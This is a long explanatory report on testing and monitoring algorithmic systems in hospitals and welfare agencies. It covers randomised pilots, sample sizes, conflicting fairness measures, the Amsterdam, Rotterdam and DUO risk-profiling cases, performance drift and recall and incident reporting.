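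Fewer biopsies could mean that the software spared healthy men a painful procedure, or that it missed cancers. Hospitals mainly offer biopsies to men with suspicious scans, so finding missed cancers requires following up the men who did not have a biopsy. Two years is too short to show an effect on survival, since almost all men diagnosed at the earliest stage live for at least five. The evidence on patient outcomes will probably have to come from complications, quality of life and how advanced cancers are at diagnosis.

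A more general concern is that companies may not produce good evidence. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, drew on five assessments they carried out for NICE under the scheme's earlier name. Companies must report their plans within six months and their progress every year, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if they do not comply. But there are no agreed standards for the quality of the data, and poor data has no clear consequence beyond a higher risk of rejection later. The plans rely mostly on records from routine use, not randomised trials. The assessors fear that companies will fail to deliver the data they promise, as often happened under similar agreements for drugs.

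The NHS could get much better evidence by randomly choosing the order in which hospitals receive the software. Hospitals still waiting would form a fair comparison group, and the rollout need not take any longer. There is time to do this, because NICE allows two years for prostate scans and for software that reads X-rays for fractures, and Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* reports four years for tools used in colonoscopy.

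### What a benefits agency would measure

Benefit agencies can run randomised pilots too. An agency could randomly select half of its incoming claims for caseworkers to handle with the system, have them handle the rest without it, and compare what happens to the claimants in each group.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct awards | Independent reviewers decide a random sample of claims again | Showing reviewers the first decision, which may sway them |
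| Wrongful refusals | Reviewers re-examine refusals, including those nobody appealed | Counting successful appeals, which leaves out people who gave up |
| Delay | Days from claim to payment, including for the slowest tenth | Reporting only an average, which can hide long waits |
| Debt | Debts that stand up to independent legal review | Counting all debts raised, which treats unlawful ones as a success |

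The last row is the most important because a trial can only show whether a system achieves the outcome that the agency chose to measure. If Australia had tested Robodebt in a perfect randomised trial and measured the money demanded, the scheme would have looked highly successful.

The DWP's random control sample tests whether its model finds requests that staff will refuse. The sample does not show whether claimants as a whole get more correct decisions with the model than without it, which a pilot would measure.

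Such a pilot need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an error rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 3% of claimants wrongly lose a payment under the old process and the agency hopes to cut that to 2%, a trial needs about 3,800 claims in each group to detect the difference. The DWP receives 7,600 advance requests in under three days, based on Big Brother Watch's estimate of a million a year. Reviewing that many files properly would take much longer, but the outcome is known within weeks, whereas the MASAI trial had to follow women for two years.

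Everyone in the pilot is entitled to the same amount under the same law, and random assignment decides only how staff check each claim. If the agency doesn't know which method makes fewer mistakes, neither group is knowingly made worse off. The objection that a government shouldn't gamble with poor people's income would be strong if random assignment gave one group a smaller award. The agency should still correct every error it finds and stop early if one group is clearly suffering. Stopping is possible, as Amsterdam showed when it dropped a welfare-fraud model after a live pilot.

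Formulas that set hours of care are harder to test in a pilot, because a person who loses help with eating or washing may come to harm before it ends. Arkansas could have started with a shadow deployment, calculating everyone's new hours while leaving the old ones in place. Nurses could then have visited the people facing the largest cuts, and the state would have learned about the coding errors without anyone losing care.

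A pilot of a system that allocates a scarce service has to follow everyone who might have received the service. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in which AI selects women for an extra scan. A city could similarly test the VI-SPDAT questionnaire by assigning some districts to use it when allocating housing and others to rely on caseworkers' judgement. After a year, it would compare deaths, hospital stays and time on the street among all homeless people in each group, because looking only at those who were housed could miss worse outcomes among the rest.

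### Whether to demand a trial first

The argument against waiting is that delay can also harm people. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its main outcome almost five years later. If the extra detection is real, a programme that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 more cancers at screening each year without AI, though some of those may never have needed treatment. By the time the trial ended, a newer version of the software was available. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt the method. Similarly, if a benefits agency postpones a good system, its staff will keep making the mistakes they make now.

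The case for waiting to adopt a system is that it is hard to remove once people depend on it. Lovell and colleagues point out that a hospital can't recover what it spent on training and connecting the software, and may have to pay again to take it out. Early adoption can also take away the chance to learn, as it did for the four health systems that could not test the second Epic sepsis model in shadow deployment. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before outsiders showed how little it added at Michigan.

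Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a compromise that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose. Developers would test a product on representative past cases before clearance, study it in real workflows around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials at several hospitals afterwards. Regulators can similarly accept less evidence before approval in return for monitoring later. Both arrangements depend on someone being willing to withdraw a product that has become popular.

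Hospital networks and agencies usually can't install a system everywhere at once. When they can't, choosing at random who gets it first takes little extra time and produces a trial, which removes much of the conflict between adopting early and waiting for evidence. Waiting for results before any wider use makes most sense where an error is severe or hard to reverse, as with software that clears scans without a radiologist or a formula that cuts somebody's care. For a tool that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, early adoption is reasonable if the contract names the outcome to measure and sets a date for switching the software off if nobody has measured it.

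## Unequal errors between groups

A system can work well on average but badly for some groups. Diagnostic software might have good overall sensitivity in a validation study but miss a third of the women with the disease. A benefits pilot might reduce wrongful investigations overall but increase them for migrants. Evaluators find these differences by calculating error rates separately for each group and comparing them. There are several error rates to compare, and they usually can't all be equal across groups.

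### Five measures

Suppose an agency uses one system on two groups of 1,000 claimants each. Group A has 100 incorrect claims and group B has 50. The system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, so it makes 80 correct flags and 90 false alarms in group A, and 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms in group B.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the whole group that the system flags | 17% | 13.5% |
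| False-positive rate | Share of people with correct claims whom it flags | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of incorrect claims that it flags | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 47% | 30% |

The fifth measure, calibration within groups, applies to the score rather than the flag. It requires the model to be well calibrated in each group, not just overall.

The false-positive rate matters most to honest claimants, while sensitivity matters most to patients with cancer. Staff can use predictive value to judge how seriously to take a flag. The selection rate is the easiest to calculate because it doesn't require knowing which flags were right, but it doesn't account for real differences between groups. For example, breast-screening software should flag women of 70 more often than women of 40, because cancer is more common in older women.

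### Why they conflict

The system above wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in both groups, but its flags are right much less often in group B. To make flags equally likely to be right in both groups while keeping sensitivity at 80%, the agency would have to cut false alarms in group B from 95 to 45. Group B's predictive value would rise to 47%, matching group A's, but its false-positive rate would fall to 4.7% while group A's stayed at 10%. An honest person in group A would then be about twice as likely as one in group B to face a wrongful check.

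Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows why:

False-positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. Equalizing PPV and the false-positive rate instead would require sensitivity to be 2.1 times as high in group B as in group A. To equalize selection rates, the agency would have to flag 170 people in group B, where only 50 claims are incorrect, so at most 29% of those flags could be correct.

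A perfectly calibrated model has the same problem. Suppose it gives each claimant either a 50% or a 5% chance of having an incorrect claim, and the agency flags everyone with the higher score. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants in one group and 100 of the 1,000 in the other get that score, half of the flags are right in both groups. But the agency wrongly flags 100 of the 860 people with correct claims in the first group (12%) and 50 of the 905 in the second (6%).

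The conflict disappears only if prevalence is the same in both groups or the system makes no mistakes. A more accurate system can still narrow several gaps at once. With 99% specificity in both groups, flags in the example would be right 90% and 81% of the time, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 17. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed a welfare model in Amsterdam, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. But an agency that can't improve its model has to choose which inequality to accept.

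### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history. Caseworkers checked every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' check so that investigators would see fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

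Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model designed to let people see how it reaches a score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that staff had labelled them using subjective judgement. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to investigators.

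The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
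| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The figures imply that staff considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. The gap could reflect a real difference in application errors or stricter judgement of non-Dutch applicants, and the model's results can't show which.

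Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't give applicants with nothing to investigate the same risk of being flagged in each group. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in both groups, the false-positive rate would still be about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate.

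On the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model therefore learned a weaker link between deserving investigation and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants. After the change, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between them in the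 percentage of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's existing bias against full-time parents.

Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city started a live pilot in 2023. The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

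The model probably caused extra investigations because staff had marked more than half of its training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

The reversal in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged instead of 80. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city also had no caseworkers' decisions from the pilot for comparison, because the model had fully replaced their first check. Randomly assigning some applications to caseworkers would have provided that comparison.

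The project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, cancelled the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. However, the entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model is better than staff at judging applications and treats most groups more equally.

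### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam had been less careful. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model with 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, to rank its 30,000 or so welfare recipients. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The code included a script to check whether the highest-scoring tenth contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never used the script. It later said it had suspended the model because other internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove.

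The journalists obtained the model and compared its scores on copies of the training data that differed in only one characteristic. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people described as having poor Dutch as the same people described as fluent. It was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the profile of a migrant mother as someone with the profile of a single Dutch man. Age affected the score more than any other input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

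Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could measure whom the model flagged but not how often it was wrong about each group. The unused script had the same limit, but it would have shown the city, with almost no effort, which groups to look at more closely.

### Removing the sensitive attribute

A system that doesn't use race or sex can still discriminate, because its other inputs usually carry information about them. Agencies often assume otherwise when they defend a system by saying that it uses neither.

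The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple written rule from 2012 to 2023 to decide which students to check for improper grants. The rule gave higher risk scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule scored more than 350,000 students and indirectly discriminated against those with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

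A system can wrongly flag one ethnic group more often than another without using any information about ethnicity. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of students in one group and 20% in another live near their parents. In each group 5% break the rules, and living near one's parents is unrelated to breaking them. A system that flags everyone who lives near their parents will wrongly flag 60% of honest students in the first group and 20% in the second.

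An input that correlates with a protected characteristic can also improve predictions, which makes it harder to decide whether to use it. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the non-profit Algorithm Audit found no statistical support for DUO's use of age or type of education. Distance from parents did help to predict improper grants, but the auditors still considered its use inappropriate because it was strongly correlated with migration background. Under EU law, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, but predictive value alone is not enough to meet that test.

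Rotterdam removed sex and several language inputs from its model in 2021. A table in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) shows that the city kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth as inputs. It calculated age at first childbirth from the ages of a mother and her oldest child, so a model could easily use this input to identify women.

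Medical images may have no demographic field to remove. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) note in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that AI can recognise patients' demographic groups from scans even when it hasn't been trained to, and may use this information as a shortcut.

Deleting the attribute altogether also makes bias harder to find and correct. Amsterdam could reweight its data only because it knew applicants' nationalities. An agency should normally keep sensitive attributes out of the score but have a secure way to use them in testing.

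### Differences between patients

The same arithmetic applies in medicine, although the more serious error is often a missed case. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a model for detecting obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays, using 1,583 examinations of men and 1,690 of women. The model's sensitivity was 74% in men and 65% in women, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052).

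A hospital shouldn't take that as evidence of equal performance. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about zero to 17 percentage points. None of the researchers' 54 comparisons by sex, age and ethnicity met their criterion for equivalence, which required the whole interval to lie within 5 points of zero. Flags were also right 13 percentage points more often for men, which is consistent with the higher prevalence of obstruction among the men (57%, compared with 43%), as in the example of groups A and B.

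Results from breast screening are more reassuring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with the first human reader within each group and found no notable differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. This comparison shows whether replacing that reader with AI would make any group worse off. But there were too few cancers among women of mixed ethnicity and in one deprivation group to draw firm conclusions about those groups. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Under the sample-size formula for sensitivity, a study that needs 246 people with the disease for one overall estimate needs 246 in every group for equally precise estimates.

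Most developers report no such results to regulators. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 (8.7%) reported performance by subgroup, and 17 of those did so by race or ethnicity. The share reporting by subgroup rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product in Japan with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

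Journal articles are only slightly better at reporting results by subgroup. Walston and colleagues found 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, of which 77 gave both the number of patients in each subgroup and the results for that subgroup. They also calculated how far sensitivity in one group can fall below the overall figure. If software has 84% sensitivity and women make up 47% of the patients with the disease, it could find every case in men and only 66% of those in women. If a group makes up 14% of cases, the software could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a hospital that sees only the overall figure can't rule them out.

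### Testing without group data

Hospitals and agencies usually know people's age and sex, but often have no reliable record of ethnicity, religion or disability. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. This can make it harder to discover that a system is harming the minorities the law is meant to protect. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows some use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it remains uncertain how the two laws fit together.

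One solution is to have a body that already holds the data do the matching. For the DUO audit, the national statistics office supplied totals by migration background, so the auditors never needed to know any student's origin. In Amsterdam, the GDPR prevented the city from giving journalists the pilot's individual records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

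Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't use demographic data. It starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster where flags vary most, grouping people by their other characteristics. It then checks on separate data whether the most heavily flagged cluster differs from everyone else. In the DUO data, that cluster contained more vocational students and more students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups known to have suffered discrimination.

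This was a fairly easy test, because those were the characteristics DUO's rule used to assign risk. The program also couldn't show that the cluster contained many students of non-European background; the auditors knew that from the national statistics. The method can suggest where to look when an agency has no group data, but someone still has to find out who is in the cluster.

Missing data doesn't explain every failure to test. Rotterdam, for example, had the gender and age of everyone it scored. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system using five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are still comparatively rare.

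### Two conclusions from Amsterdam

Critics and supporters of Smart Check draw opposite lessons from its failure. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security. It argues that a score makes someone a suspect for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they did, and that equalising errors only spreads the harm more evenly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that balancing the model by nationality might still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

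Amsterdam's advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates also opposed the project, calling the algorithm disproportionate in 2022 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, if a system had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, four of every five people it flagged for fraud would be innocent of it. Smart Check also screened for honest mistakes, which are more common, but the council was right to ask whether the problem justified the intrusion.

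Supporters reply that the process worked. The city set out what the model had to achieve, tested it on real applications, and stopped after 1,600 of them, whereas Rotterdam used its model for years. Cancelling the model also didn't make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls the cancellation a decision to return to a biased process. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

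The supporters are right that testing stopped a bad system, but only the live pilot did so. The model had passed the earlier tests after reweighting, so an agency that relied on them would have adopted it. One failed model with unrepresentative training data is also weak evidence that no such model could work. Amnesty's stronger evidence is that it knows of no published evaluation that found high predictive performance in a welfare fraud model.

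Both sides mostly compare the model with caseworkers, but agencies can also choose people at random. Random checks give every group the same selection rate, false-positive rate and sensitivity, apart from chance. They also don't require profiling anyone, but they find fewer errors. In Rotterdam, about 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken some rule, deliberately or not. According to the city's internal evaluation, its model did 50% better than random selection, which would mean roughly 32% of its flags were right.

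That gain of about 11 percentage points doesn't seem enough to justify repeatedly sending investigators into the homes of poor migrant mothers, though it might justify asking people for a missing document. The evidence from Amsterdam doesn't support a complete ban, but an agency should use random checks unless a live trial shows that its model finds substantially more errors without concentrating wrongful investigations on one group.

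## Monitoring performance after deployment

A system that passes a live trial can perform worse later, even if its software stays the same. Patients, claimants, forms and treatments change, while the model keeps applying what it learned from older records. Drift is a change in the population, the data or the outcome that alters a system's performance over time. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA calls the resulting change in performance "performance drift" and counts changes in clinical practice among its causes.

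### Three kinds of drift

| What changes | In a hospital | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new scanner produces sharper images than the ones the model learned from | A new online form words the question about income differently |
| The prevalence | A winter virus fills the wards, so a smaller share of patients has the disease the model looks for | A recession brings in many honest first-time claimants, so a smaller share of claims is incorrect |
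| The link between inputs and outcome | A new virus causes the fever and fast breathing that used to point to bacterial sepsis | The government raises the savings limit, so savings that used to make a claim incorrect no longer do |

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, use the standard terms covariate shift, for a change in the characteristics of the population, and concept drift, for a change in how those characteristics relate to the target. Real events often combine several kinds of change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

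A hospital can detect a change in inputs without knowing who turned out to be ill, but changes in prevalence or in the link between inputs and illness are harder to detect. In the example of the hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the system raises 170 flags and 47% are right. If prevalence halves, it raises 135 flags and only 30% are right. If the link weakens instead and sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it raises 160 flags and 44% are right. Staff would hardly notice this second change, although the system would miss 30 ill patients instead of 20.

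### Building a monitoring scheme

Suppose this hospital sees 1,000 such patients every month. It first needs to log each case, including the software version, the inputs, the score, any flag and what staff did next, including any override. The inputs should be the ones the model received at the time, because laboratories later correct results and fill in missing ones. If nurses used to dismiss half of the alerts and now dismiss four in five, something has changed in the model or on the ward, and the hospital can see this in the log long before it knows the patients' outcomes.

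Next, the hospital has to establish which patients had the condition. Someone who can't see the system's output should decide this from laboratory results and later notes. For sepsis, the answer is available within days, but a breast-screening programme may not learn for two years which cancers it missed.

The hospital then charts five measures each month: missing inputs, flags, overrides, the share of flags that were right, and sensitivity. It should also break down the main ones by patient group.

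Each chart needs limits that separate a real change from ordinary variation. A common choice is three standard deviations either side of the expected number. For flags, that gives:

170 ± 3 × √(1,000 × 0.17 × 0.83) = 170 ± 36

The alarm goes off if the number of flags falls below 134 or rises above 206. Chance alone would set it off about once in 30 years. With narrower limits of two standard deviations, chance would set it off about once every two years, and a hospital with 20 such charts would get roughly one false alarm a month. Setting these limits involves the same trade-off as setting the system's own threshold, because staff will also stop reading monitoring alarms if there are too many.

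A broken laboratory feed that pushed the number of flags to 230 would set off this alarm at once. If prevalence halved, the alarm would have about an even chance of going off in any month. The alarm would almost never catch the fall in sensitivity to 70%, so the hospital can't rely on charts of inputs and flags alone.

Someone must have the authority to switch the system off. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety organisation ECRI, asks hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. A ward nurse might need to override the system at night, but the decision to restart it should wait for someone who has seen the evidence. The hospital also needs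 a plan for working without the system, or staff will hesitate to turn it off.

In a 2024 survey published by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one person or committee accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter of hospitals named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each hospital should still name one person who can act on an alarm immediately.

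### How many cases it takes

Suppose a large study has established that sensitivity is 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. It needs this many people with the condition:

n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

At 10% prevalence, the hospital in the example would need outcomes for 1,370 patients, about six weeks' worth. At 1% prevalence, it would need outcomes for about 13,700. It would need more if the original 80% came from a small local study, because that figure is also uncertain. Comparing two samples of equal size would take about 290 people with the condition in each.

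Under the broadest definition of sepsis, the two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study each averaged about nine cases a month. Each would need 15 months to collect 137 cases, and staff would have to verify about 15,000 encounters. If sensitivity had dropped on the first day, the model would have missed about 14 additional patients by then.

Such a hospital can still detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 50% after about 20 cases, or a little over two months. Pooling data helps detect smaller declines, since 20 hospitals of this size would collect 137 cases in about three weeks. But pooling can hide a local failure. If sensitivity fell to 50% at one of the 20 hospitals and stayed at 80% elsewhere, the pooled figure would be 78.5%, too small a drop to cause concern. A small hospital in a regional scheme therefore still needs its own charts of inputs and flags.

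### Missing and distorted outcomes

Monitoring depends on the hospital or agency learning the true outcome of each case, and using the system can make that harder. Imagine a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate in the next day. Without treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 who would not. Doctors treat everyone flagged, which prevents 40 of the 80 deteriorations. The records then show 60 deteriorations, 40 of them in flagged patients. Because the treatment worked, measured sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%, and the share of flags that appear correct is 24% instead of 47%.

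The monitoring chart would show a serious decline in performance because the system was helping patients. Retraining the model on these records would make matters worse, because the model would then underestimate the danger of the warning signs.

This problem affects predictions of events that staff can prevent, but not software that looks for an existing tumour, because treatment doesn't change what was on the scan. To check predictions, clinicians who can't see the alerts could judge from the notes whether each patient was already deteriorating at the time of the alert. The most direct test is to silence a few alerts at random and compare outcomes with and without them. That would be hard to defend for sepsis, but reasonable for a model that predicts missed appointments.

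Benefits agencies usually find fraud and error only in the claims they investigate. Suppose a model flags 10,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators find that 3,000 of the flagged claims are incorrect. The agency knows that 30% of its flags are right, but not how many of the other 90,000 claims are incorrect. If claimants start making a new kind of error that the model doesn't recognise, investigators won't see it, and the 30% figure won't change.

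Investigating a random sample of the unflagged claims repairs this. Suppose the agency checks 1,000 of them and finds 20 incorrect, or 2%. Each claim in the sample represents 90 others like it, counting itself, so the estimates are:

Missed claims = 90,000 × 0.02 = 1,800

Sensitivity = 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 1,800) = 63%

The sample is small, so the true sensitivity could be from about 52% to 73%. Checking more claims narrows this range, and repeating the sample every year shows whether sensitivity is changing. The DWP already checks some low-scoring requests for benefit advances. Investigators should not know which claims the model flagged, because they may investigate those more thoroughly.

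A screening programme can use the same method by having a radiologist read a random sample of the mammograms that software cleared on its own. However, cancers are so rare among cleared scans that a sample of 1,000 might contain none. Random sampling also can't solve the problem in the deterioration example, because the treatment has changed the outcomes of everyone who received it.

### What the law requires

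American law relies mainly on reports of harm. Developers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The FDA can also order a study of a particular device. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* quotes the agency's description of such a study as "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection and analysis of data, which is what detecting drift requires. Without such an order, a slow loss of sensitivity may go unreported, because a missed diagnosis looks like bad luck rather than a fault in the device.

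European device law requires every developer to run a post-market surveillance system and report serious incidents. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems once its postponed rules take effect. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, and to suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Article 72 requires developers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life.

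Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against migrants by a fraud model could qualify. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only those breaches, because device law already covers injuries.

A benefits agency that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, so it will owe all of these duties. The Act also requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months. A small hospital that needs 15 months to detect a moderate decline should keep them longer.

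American hospitals also have voluntary guidance, published in 2025 by the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them. It recommends that hospitals monitor their tools regularly, and more closely where the risk is higher, and that they report incidents confidentially to bodies such as patient safety organisations. American benefit agencies have no comparable channel, and if one state's eligibility software starts refusing valid claims, nobody has to warn other states that bought the same product.

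### Recalls and incident reports

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 20 recalls had stayed unresolved for more than three years. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Part of that difference may reflect how new these products are, because a device cleared two years ago has had no time for a late recall.

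The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw numbers for 903 devices. Developers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was weaker after adjustment for other features, when devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, with plausible values from 0.84 to 3.52.

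The same study found 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The most common problem was staff using the product in a way the developer had not expected, which a chart of the model's accuracy on correctly entered data would not show. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so many recalls probably had little to do with AI.

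Lin and colleagues found that recalls and adverse-event reports were less common for AI devices than for other devices cleared through the same route. Either the AI devices are safer or their failures are harder to notice. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. Ren and colleagues searched the American database of adverse events and European safety notices, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their study appeared in neither.

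Investigators can also learn little from the reports the American database does contain. Of the 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that Babic and colleagues linked to AI devices, 63% involved two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. They also attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the counts in their table give about 82% for the four largest product types. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were classified as deaths, and the text of both indicated that the device was not responsible.

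Developers have to classify each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Software that works as designed but performs badly on a new population doesn't fit any of these categories until somebody is hurt. The hospitals' lobby group wants the FDA to add fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients it is now used on. These fields would help if someone at the hospital has measured both.

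### How many hospitals check

In the ONC survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after installation, and another 18% did not know. A hospital that checked only one model out of ten would count toward the 79%. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey, with a slightly wider group of hospitals, to measure how many checked most or all of their models. By that measure, 66% checked accuracy on their own patients, 53% checked for bias, 53% monitored performance after deployment, and a third did none of the three.

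The survey results are self-reported, and only about half of the invited hospitals replied. Hospitals that reported "monitoring" could have meant anything from monthly charts to a yearly meeting. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons that researchers gave for weak testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, and the belief that nobody requires it. Hospitals with high profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test.

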